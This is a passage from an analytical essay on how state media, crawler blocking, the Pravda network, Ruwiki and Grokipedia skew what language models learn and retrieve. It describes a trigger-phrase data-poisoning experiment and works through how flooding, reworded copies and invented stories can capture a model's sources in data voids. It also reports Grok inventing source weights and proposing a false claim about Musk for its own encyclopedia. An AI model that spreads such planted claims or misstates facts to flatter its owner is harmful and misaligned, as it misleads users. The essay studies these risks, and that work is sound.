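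The new analysis leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. In the paper, judges compared refusals like any other answers, and a refusal usually lost to an answer with some content. Leaving these questions out removes that source of confusion but may introduce another, because models probably refuse the most sensitive questions. *Cross-National Audit* gives a refusal rate of 33.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. The team also clearly improved the judging by using a panel of six models from different developers for most of the answers. In the paper's main results, GPT-4o had judged OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus had judged Anthropic's.

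DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows a weakness in comparing a model's answers across languages. Its English answers about China were full of praise and described the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". Its Chinese answers were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, which makes the model look fairly even. *Cross-Model Audit* also compared the models with one another in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. A test that measures only the difference between two languages will make a model that is equally slanted in both look neutral, and paired political prompts have the same weakness.

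Newer models also completed more of the state phrases from memory, as expected, since larger models generally memorise more. Part of the increase may come from the test itself. *Memorization Evidence* explains that only the newer models were instructed to continue each phrase without commenting on it.

### Independent outlets leave the crawl

Li and colleagues looked beyond China. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training corpora that also draw on Common Crawl, and extracted 118 million pages in 114 languages from state media outlets in 136 countries. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. They took ratings of government control from the State Media Monitor database and reduced its seven levels to two, controlled and independent.

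Controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets stayed about the same. In 2024 and 2025, the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its former level, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers starting to block web crawlers.

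Blocking can greatly change the share of pages that come from controlled outlets. Suppose a crawl contains 70 pages from controlled outlets and 30 from independent ones. If the independent outlets block the crawler and only 5 of their pages remain, the controlled share rises from 70% to 93%, even though the controlled outlets have published nothing new.

State media of all kinds make up only 0.2 to 0.6% of pages in the English corpus, so the 93% figure does not mean that the corpus is full of government news. Multiplying the two percentages shows that controlled outlets supplied about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, a modest increase, while independent state outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The main change is therefore that public broadcasters nearly disappeared from the corpus. Neither group includes private newspapers, and Li and colleagues did not calculate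 what share of all news comes from controlled outlets, which would be more useful.

The ratings also affect the result. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year. Those ratings moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled, so an article that Voice of America published in 2014 counts as controlled. Under the 2025 ratings, 58.3% of the 15.7 million American pages in English come from controlled outlets, compared with none under the previous ratings. That is more English pages than Russia's outlets supply. When Li and colleagues used the 2022 ratings instead, the controlled share still rose from 33% to 82%. The rise is therefore real, but "controlled" is a broad label that covers Voice of America and Qatar's Al Jazeera as well as Russia's RT.

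State media have a much larger share of the corpus in some smaller languages.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share does not always mean government control, since it can come from public broadcasters, as it does in Nynorsk and Māori. The controlled and independent shares do not always add up to 100% because some outlets have no rating. The Uyghur figure is particularly hard to interpret because the controlled group includes Radio Free Asia, an American outlet that has published in Uyghur and is critical of Beijing. Even so, a model that learns Uyghur or Turkmen from this corpus depends heavily on a few governments.

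The 0.2% for Chinese is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but the two teams used different corpora and counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted state text wherever it appeared. Counting by website misses state text on other sites, such as the novel site and the machine manufacturer's, and in Chinese most of the matching text is on sites like these.

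### Why one rule gives several neutral answers

A model could apply the rule of proportion perfectly and still give different answers in different languages. Suppose the bridge from the earlier example collapsed in a country whose government scripts its newspapers. As before, fifteen of the twenty English accounts blame the design, four blame maintenance and one blames sabotage. In the national language, two accounts blame the design and one blames maintenance, while thirty-seven newspapers print a ministry's script that blames saboteurs.

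| Accounts the model counts | Design | Maintenance | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| National language only | 5% | 2.5% | 92.5% |
| Both languages | 28% | 8% | 63% |
| Both languages, with the script counted once | 71% | 21% | 8% |

The answer in English is mostly about a design fault, while the one in the national language is almost entirely about saboteurs. Each answer covers the two explanations in proportion to the sources in that language. A Wikipedia editor might rule the thirty-seven newspapers unreliable, but a model would first have to recognise them as state mouthpieces, and some may be commercial papers with a decent record on other subjects.

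If a program can recognise the thirty-seven articles as copies of the script, counting the script once brings the combined answer close to the English one. This doesn't correct for reports that censors prevented. If ten local engineers would have blamed the design but could not publish, their accounts are missing from every row of the table.

The proportions of different accounts in a language model's corpus shift its answers toward one side or the other, even though the model doesn't tally accounts like this when it learns. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules don't specify which row of the table a model should use.

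Li and colleagues' retrieval experiment on disputed territories is a rough test of some of these choices. Answers differed most between languages when the system searched only one claimant's media for each question and the articles were in English. Governments publish these English articles mainly for foreigners. The researchers could not tell whether the articles are more one-sided or whether the models give more weight to English text.

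The study's measure of bias compares answers in the language of the country that holds a territory with answers in the other claimants' languages. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second agree with the reference answers, the measure is 100%, because the first rate is 100% higher than the second. With English-language state media, the measure exceeded 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. The study also tested GPT-4o and its smaller version. All four models are from 2024, and the researchers left testing newer ones to later work, so the effects may well be a different size now.

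Searching all the claimants' media together made the answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with the reference answers from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues describe this as a loss of factuality, which is a bit too strong for some of these disputes. If one country controls an island and another has the better legal claim, a model that disagrees with Wikipedia about whose island it is has not necessarily made a factual error. The experiment shows that state media change the answers, but for some territories it can't show that the answers get worse.

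### How a baseline moves without a plan

The Nature study found no evidence that governments had set out to influence language models, Good Authority reports. The Chinese scripts in the study date to 2012, when their intended audience was newspaper readers. The Pravda network, by contrast, publishes on a scale that makes more sense for machines than for human readers.

Independent publishers that block crawlers do so to protect their income. Many depend on subscriptions or advertising, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing AI companies for using their articles without payment. State outlets are funded by governments and often keep their articles free to reach readers. When independent publishers block crawlers and state outlets stay open, the source baseline shifts towards the state outlets.

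Waight and colleagues found a more benign case of the same effect in vaccination schedules. They asked models, in various languages, when children in different countries should get each vaccine. The most common answer was the American schedule, whatever the language. But for countries with a different schedule, the models were more likely to give the correct local one instead of the American one if few people elsewhere spoke the country's language. The health ministries had presumably published their advice to inform parents, without considering its effect on models.

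A government that already runs its country's press can influence models this way at no extra cost, and now that the effect is public, it has a reason to do so deliberately. Developers have no equally cheap way to undo it. Having a model translate every question into English before answering would probably close the gap between languages, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove only the visible symptom. Every user would then depend on the English corpus, which has lost most of its public broadcasters.

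## The Pravda network: mass publishing aimed at chatbots

The Pravda network ("pravda" is Russian for "truth") consists of dozens of websites that copy pro-Russian news, translate it automatically and publish it around the clock. Unlike China's scripted newspapers, it has few human readers, and its operators may have built it largely for machines to read.

VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering foreign influence online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *“Pravda” Network*, an investigation by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks influence operations, connects it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The sites only repost articles from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels. Most sites target a country, but some target NATO, the French president or speakers of a particular language. The Basque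 site seemed to carry nothing about the Basques. The site for Syria appeared shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

The most cited estimate of the network's output comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. The group counted 2,134 articles published over 48 hours by ten of the network's 97 sites, ranging from 3 on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language one. Scaled up to all the sites, this gives more than 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate is rough, since one site supplied over half the sample. It is probably too low, because the United States site, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined.

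NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, later presented the estimate as the number of articles published in 2024, although the sample came from early 2025. Its report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), added that this material is "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", although nobody had shown that for more than a handful of the articles.

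### Evidence about the network's purpose

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of material so that language models will learn or retrieve it. It suspected the Pravda network of doing this because the sites are so unpleasant to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. One of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The main group of sites also dates from February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out.

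This evidence is not conclusive. A cheap automated operation would produce ugly sites whatever its purpose, and the oldest parts of the network date from 2014, long before chatbots were popular. The American Sunlight Project lists two other possible motives, which could coexist with grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people come across their stories somewhere, or to show people the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim easier to believe.

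People who think the network targets chatbots often quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that in January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan has his own websites, and his remark doesn't show what the network's operators intended.

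There is better evidence of intent to influence chatbots for a different operator, the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor that also planned to copy Wikipedia. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 leaked documents from the agency. They include a plan for about 200,000 web pages for Germany, with hundreds of edits a month, to promote chosen narratives in search results and AI systems. It is reasonable to suspect the Pravda network of the same aim, but no comparable documents from its operators have come out.

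### Links from Wikipedia and the press

A site with few readers can still have influence if other sites cite it. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published with CheckFirst in March 2025, counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

| Wikipedia edition | Links to the network |
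|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| 37 other editions | 166 |

Nearly four fifths of the links were in Russian and Ukrainian, and the most linked domain was crimea-news.com, the network's oldest. DFRLab sees signs of strategy in monthly surges of new links and in similar biographies across languages, but the count does not show who added the links or why. Many of the links on the Ukrainian edition supported detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which a Kremlin agent would probably not want to publicise. An editor looking for a local report on a Crimean election or a dead officer could easily have found one of these sites without knowing it belonged to the network.

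Professional writers have also treated the network as a credible source. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 sites that had linked to the network within a year. Researchers reviewed one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. Some 81% of the pages, including ones from *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*, treated the linked article as credible, and only 3% explained that it came from an influence operation. Search engines tend to treat a link as a sign of trust even when the page disputes the article, so each of these links may have helped the network rank higher. The network's claims also now appear on sites that developers are unlikely to block.

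### From Common Crawl to a model's weights

Blocking a domain can keep the network out of retrieval, but it comes too late for a model that has already learned the text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the Common Crawl archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

The thousandfold rise mostly reflects a change in what the crawler collected, because the site had been adding pages since 2023. It offers crawlers a sitemap, a file that lists its pages, which makes it easy to copy in bulk. Common Crawl releases about 2 billion pages a month, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only one page in 50,000. They would make up a much larger share of the pages on a subject such as Ukrainian biological laboratories, as Chinese state text did for political leaders.

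DFRLab notes that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, because developers remove duplicates, filter the pages and score their quality before training. To find out what had got through, DFRLab ran a completion test like the one for Chinese state phrases, giving the first sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat training. The test could not work for the Pravda network because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. DFRLab used other propaganda for comparison.

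| Material | In Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| One RT article on alleged American biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without article text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, spread through Glassbridge | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

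The number of archived pages was thus a poor guide to what the model had memorised. Repetition may explain part of the difference, since 17 copies of one article are easier to memorise than thousands of separate pages. Glassbridge failed by accident, because its sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the crawler saved pages without the articles. DFRLab predicts that the 40,000 pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". They may, since a model can also absorb a point of view from pages it can't reproduce, which this test would miss. But DFRLab's results give little reason for that much confidence, and the same test on a model trained on 2025 crawls would be more informative.

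DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise a model's answers, but the experiment's result was narrower. Each document contained a rare trigger phrase followed by random text. After training on them, models with up to 13 billion weights produced gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase, and otherwise behaved normally. Larger models needed no more poisoned documents than small ones, even though they had trained on far more clean text. This is a serious security finding, but the experiment did not change any model's political stance. The trigger phrase presumably appeared almost nowhere else in the training data, so no other text offset the effect of the poisoned documents. A model that trains on an article claiming that Crimea "rejoined" Russia also trains on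 an enormous number of other articles about Crimea.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

Most of the public alarm comes from a March 2025 audit in which NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of responses, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*.

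Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, all now old. Four separate sessions per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern produced 416 answers. Only 21 of these (5%) supported a false claim. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 answers (8%), and four of those answers used the links to support a false claim.

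The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he did. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and required a yes or no before any explanation. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes the three kinds of prompt in NewsGuard's 2024 audit: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and an open request for disinformation. The percentages from 2025 fit the same design, since three prompts for each of 15 stories and ten chatbots would make 450 answers, 151 of them repeating a false story. Two thirds of the prompts would then have pushed the chatbot towards the wrong answer, whereas none of Alyukov and colleagues' did.

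The two teams also classified answers differently. In its 2024 audit, NewsGuard counted 152 answers out of 570 that stated a false story as fact and 29 that repeated one with a warning, for a combined rate of 31.75%. Without the answers that carried a warning, the rate would have been 26.7%. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. If NewsGuard combined the two categories again in 2025, this difference explains a few percentage points of the gap, but not most of it.

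The samples differed as well. All of NewsGuard's stories came from the network, while three of the 13 questions concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. NewsGuard also tested smaller products such as You.com and Inflection's Pi. Timing may also have mattered, because Alyukov and colleagues collected their answers on 22 April 2025, after fact-checkers and developers had had weeks to respond to NewsGuard's report. When Alena Radina of the University of Technology Sydney later tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, both called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS (2025)).

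Both audits have weaknesses. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or coding scheme, which makes its 33% figure hard to check. Alongside the audit, NewsGuard launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence, so it had a commercial interest in the problem, though this doesn't make its count wrong.

The 416 answers in the other study are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are 32 answers to each of 13 questions, all in English. All 34 links to the network came from five questions. On three of these, Copilot cited the network every time. Gemini never cited it, but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Counting links is therefore a poor way to measure how many false claims a chatbot repeats. The researchers could not rule out that the chatbots had made up some of these errors, although several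 chatbots made the same ones.

Neither percentage measures how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. If one question in 10,000 concerned a story like these, a 33% failure rate would affect 33 answers in a million, and a 5% rate would affect five.

NewsGuard's own results also changed considerably between March and May. Its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time in May, counting non-answers as failures. The March figure, counted the same way, was almost 52%. The chatbots may have improved, or the May stories may have been easier to refute.

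### Later audits

Researchers have since tested newer chatbots and other Russian sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined which sources chatbots cited on five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front under EU sanctions (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, for Euronews). Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, and InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) report the results. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots only on subjects that mainstream outlets had hardly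 covered.

| Audit | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 from four chatbots, in five languages | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 from five models | 16.6% supported or amplified the claims, 52% refuted them |
| NPR, August 2026 | 180 from six chatbots | About three quarters debunked the story |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from two models, on contested or false claims | About 70% repeated the claim |

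In the first of these, only two links in the whole audit went to the Pravda network. The other Russian sources included RT, Sputnik and sites with ties to Russian intelligence. The prompt also made a difference here, with chatbots citing such sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% when the user demanded material for a fixed opinion. A citation isn't necessarily a fault if the user asked for Russia's position. *Talking points* also shows how blocked material can still be cited through a repost. ChatGPT cited an RT article on alleged Ukrainian war crimes in three languages, from an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it.

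The network is more visible in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), which found around 130 citations of disinformation sources in answers about Russia and Ukraine. Roughly three quarters of these were to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the studies used different chatbots and questions.

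NPR's experiment included ordinary web searches, which most audits leave out. NPR asked one neutral and one leading question about each false story. The chatbots were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a story entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that such queries are rare, a fair point about all these audits. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, presented a fake story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

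The 70% repetition rate in GDI's study is less alarming than it looks because it includes answers that attributed the claim to a source. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 answered that the Russian defence ministry had claimed the capture, that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and that it could not find independent confirmation. GDI counted this as repeating the claim, but it is roughly what a good Wikipedia editor would write. Claude presented a claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral Large, the figures were 48% and about 34%. Mistral was also inconsistent, and its eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

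All of these chatbots could search the web. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web search, so its results better reflect what the models learned in training. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the test had 75 questions in three languages on 14 propaganda narratives. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that Claude models took six of the top ten places and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which could have favoured other Claude models, although disinformation experts had checked its grading. Mistral's weak results in both this test and GDI's suggest that a developer's training choices matter, regardless of what the network publishes.

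### Grooming and data voids

There are two explanations for why chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims. One, called LLM grooming, is that the network has published so much. The other is that there are data voids, subjects on which little credible material exists, so poor sources dominate search results. Researchers first described data voids in search engines, and chatbots that rely on search engines have the same problem.

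If the volume of publishing is enough by itself, chatbots should repeat the network's claims even on well-covered subjects, and more often as it publishes more. If the cause is a lack of reliable sources, they should repeat the claims mostly on obscure questions, and a few good articles should prevent many of these failures even while the network keeps publishing.

The evidence so far suggests that chatbots repeat the network's claims mainly when reliable sources on a topic are scarce. In the study of 416 answers, none of the 96 answers to general questions cited the network. All the links to it appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. In NPR's test, every chatbot rejected the story that Ukraine had bombed one of its own famous monasteries, an event that many outlets had covered. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the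 University of Zurich, told NPR that in his working paper AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and others also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers when they are included in its training data.

This evidence is mostly about retrieval. A chatbot that absorbed a claim in training would have no link to cite, so a lack of citations can't rule out grooming through training data. Some of the narrow questions also closely followed stories on the network's sites, and a search engine would tend to return those pages whichever account is correct.

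The two accounts are also compatible, because a void is a place where a publisher's grooming can work. Alyukov and colleagues argue that an operation aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network translates everything it can find. But translation takes so little effort that the network doesn't need to choose its subjects. If it publishes millions of articles, some of them will be the only thing anyone has written on a subject.

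A propagandist can also create a data void, most easily by inventing a story, because reliable outlets don't report events that never happened. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent pilot. Until a fact-checker notices such a story, anyone who searches for the name will find only the false account. The capture of Volnoye, a real village, was also invented, and newspapers don't publish stories to report that a village has not been captured.

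Some voids exist without anyone creating them. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the risk in Icelandic, a small language, during a contested referendum. On many of the study's questions, there was little or no trustworthy Icelandic material for a chatbot to find. Someone who wanted to influence the vote could publish a modest number of articles in Icelandic and face hardly any competition, which would be impossible in English. Voids also grow when independent outlets block crawlers or close.

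### The arithmetic of flooding

Suppose that 90 of 100 reports on an event support account A and 10 support account B. Someone then writes one new report supporting B and publishes 900 copies of it on new websites.

A summariser that counts every page now finds 910 reports for B out of 1,000. B's share has risen from 10% to 91%, although only one person has written anything new. If the summariser recognises the copies and counts them as one report, B has 11 reports out of 101, or about 11%. If it uses a fixed list of sources drawn up before the copies appeared, B stays at 10% because none of the new sites are on the list.

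| How the summariser counts | B's share with 90 reports for A | B's share with none for A |
|---|---|---|
| Every page | 91% | 100% |
| Copies once | 11% | 100% |
| Fixed source list | 10% | 100% |

With 90 reports for A, counting copies once and using a fixed list of sources both work well, but they fail in different ways. If copies count once, B draws level with A when 80 copies pass for independent reports, and a language model can reword an article 80 times for very little money. The American Sunlight Project notes that outsiders don't know how thoroughly developers remove duplicates, and the network's translations make duplicates harder to remove. An attacker can't flood a fixed list, like Wikipedia's ratings of sources, from outside and has to get B into a listed publication. That costs more, but 81% of the pages linking to the network treated it as trustworthy, which suggests that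 it isn't always difficult. A fixed list also shuts out honest new outlets.

The last column shows a data void, where A has no reports. B gets 100% under every rule because each rule only divides up the reports that exist. The original 10 reports would be enough for this, without the flood. If none of those 10 came from a listed source, the fixed list would leave nothing to count, and the summariser would have to say so or look elsewhere.

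Blocking known propaganda sites has the same limitation. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. The list reduced the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 to one. Yet 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. The claims had presumably reached other sites as well, and blocking the worst sources did not add better ones.

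When reliable sources have not covered a claim, a summariser can do better only if it treats their silence as evidence. One of Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye included the fact that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that follows the front line closely, did not list the village among Russia's recent captures. That is a good reason to doubt the claim, because the institute would probably have reported a real capture. Silence is much weaker evidence when no reliable source was following the subject, as with many of the questions in Icelandic.

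## Replacing or filtering the sources: Ruwiki, Grokipedia and TildeOpen

The operators of the Pravda network add pages to the web without removing any. Others have openly created replacement encyclopedias or removed documents from a model's training data. Ruwiki is a copy of the Russian Wikipedia that its editors have altered to fit Russian law. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk considers Wikipedia biased and offers Grokipedia as an alternative. The Latvian company Tilde excluded some Russian-language text from the training data for its model TildeOpen because it judged that censorship had distorted the text.

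### What Ruwiki changed

Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of the Wikimedia movement's association in Russia, launched Ruwiki, a fork of Russian Wikipedia, in June 2023. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the originals. Both sites run on the same software and keep page histories, so the researchers could find the version that Ruwiki had copied and attribute any later difference to Ruwiki's editors.

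By September 2023 those editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75% of the total. Another 17,745 were unavailable, and the rest were exact copies. In nearly half of the changed articles, the editors had altered only tags, references or other elements outside the text. But the changed articles accounted for about 14% of the Russian Wikipedia's page views. The editors had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine.

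The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarise the changes, and then sorted the summaries into groups.

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving territory from Ukraine to Russia | 24% | A bay in Ukraine's Kherson region is now in the "Kherson region of Russia" |
| Renaming the war | 11% | General references to military action replace "invasion" |
| Removing warnings to edit with care | 10% | The article on a medal "For the Return of Crimea" loses its warning |
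| Rewording sanctions | 8% | A man is still under sanctions, but no longer "due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine" |
| Labelling medicines under Russian law | 5% | The article on the drug trimetozine gains a tag |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% | |
| Updating other labels and templates | 30% | Some pages gain age ratings |
| Other | 10% | |

Changes to territory, sanctions and the name of the war make up about 44% of those the researchers sorted, or roughly 13,000 articles. Many of the others look harmless, such as a new broadcast time for a television programme. The shares are approximate because GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each change fitted its group.

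Ruwiki's editors also changed the citations, mostly adding links to the Russian government and the administrations of occupied territories, and often deleting links to Ukrainian government websites. They made 53% of their edits on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on the Russian Wikipedia. This may be because Ruwiki pays its editors, or because Wikipedia's volunteers are spread over more time zones.

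The few changes in Ruwiki may affect a language model more than a general comparison would suggest. Such a comparison would find the two encyclopedias almost identical, much as the 2011 quality study found little wrong with the Croatian edition. Medeyko has announced a plan to train models on Ruwiki, but Trokhymovych and his co-authors did not measure the effect of doing so. If a developer combined both encyclopedias and removed exact duplicates, the unchanged articles would appear once, while the altered ones could remain alongside their originals. The model would then be trained on two versions of the articles that Russia disputes. If a developer used only Ruwiki, the model would be trained only on Russia's version.

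The study covers Ruwiki's first months and excludes articles the site's editors wrote from scratch, so it provides little evidence about what the site contains now.

### How Grok writes and corrects Grokipedia

Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and "an extension of legacy media propaganda". He promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026.

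xAI has not published how it makes the articles. According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles "and add, modify, and delete". *LLMpedia* (2026) infers that Grok also retrieves documents while it writes, partly because one published article still contained its exchange with an external tool. Other articles blended several people with the same name.

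xAI has not published a rule for choosing sources either. Rhododendrites, the Wikipedia editor who wrote about Grokipedia's top-down control, asked Grok how it ranks sources. Grok produced a table that put official records and posts by verified users of X, Musk's social network, near the top. Another Wikipedia editor, HaeB, objected that chatbots are unreliable about their own workings, then repeated the question and got a very different table, with numerical weights that Grok had apparently invented. Rhododendrites replied that the question was closer to a stunt than to research, and that anyone who reads a few dozen articles can see the reliance on primary sources. Reading the articles may show this reliance, but it doesn't establish what rule Grokipedia uses to choose sources.

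Readers can't edit Grokipedia articles directly. They submit suggestions through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects them. In the first months this typically took about three minutes, but around 24 April 2026 Grok stopped reviewing suggestions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found 13,002 suggestions still waiting for a decision in the summer. Factual corrections made up 97% of all submissions, so spam does not explain the halt. Before April, the system had accepted about three quarters of those corrections. In June, the article on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, did not mention the company's stock market listing, although several readers had pointed it out.

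The public log of these decisions is also unreliable. After a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia in March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted appeared as rejected, because the software could no longer find the passages they referred to. The log had recorded ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. After the rewrite, nine of them appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

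Grok proposes many of the changes to Grokipedia itself. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that on 31 January 2026 Grok suggested adding a sentence to Musk's entry saying that the files on Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him. The sentence was false, because a batch released the day before mentioned him several times, though a mention in those files is not evidence of wrongdoing. On Wikipedia, somebody other than the author would probably have checked the claim.

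By 30 September Grok was again checking some entries and processing readers' suggestions, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). The appeals process works again, at least in part, but for about five months readers could submit corrections and none were reviewed.

### Overlap with Wikipedia and choice of sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia within days of its launch. They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. They also used a model to score how similar passages were in meaning to those in the matching Wikipedia articles, with 1 meaning identical. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90, and the others averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice were still partly verbatim copies. One of these, on an Indian power station, repeated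 Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok rewrote Wikipedia's best articles more than its weak ones, and articles on controversial subjects more than others. About 93% of the articles on controversial topics lacked the notice. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that a similarity score can miss important changes. For example, Ruwiki changed the location of a bay from Ukraine to Russia, which would hardly affect the score.

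The two encyclopedias differ more in their sources.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Academic sites among the 100 most cited | 2 | 19 |
| News outlets among the 100 most cited | 40 | 29 |

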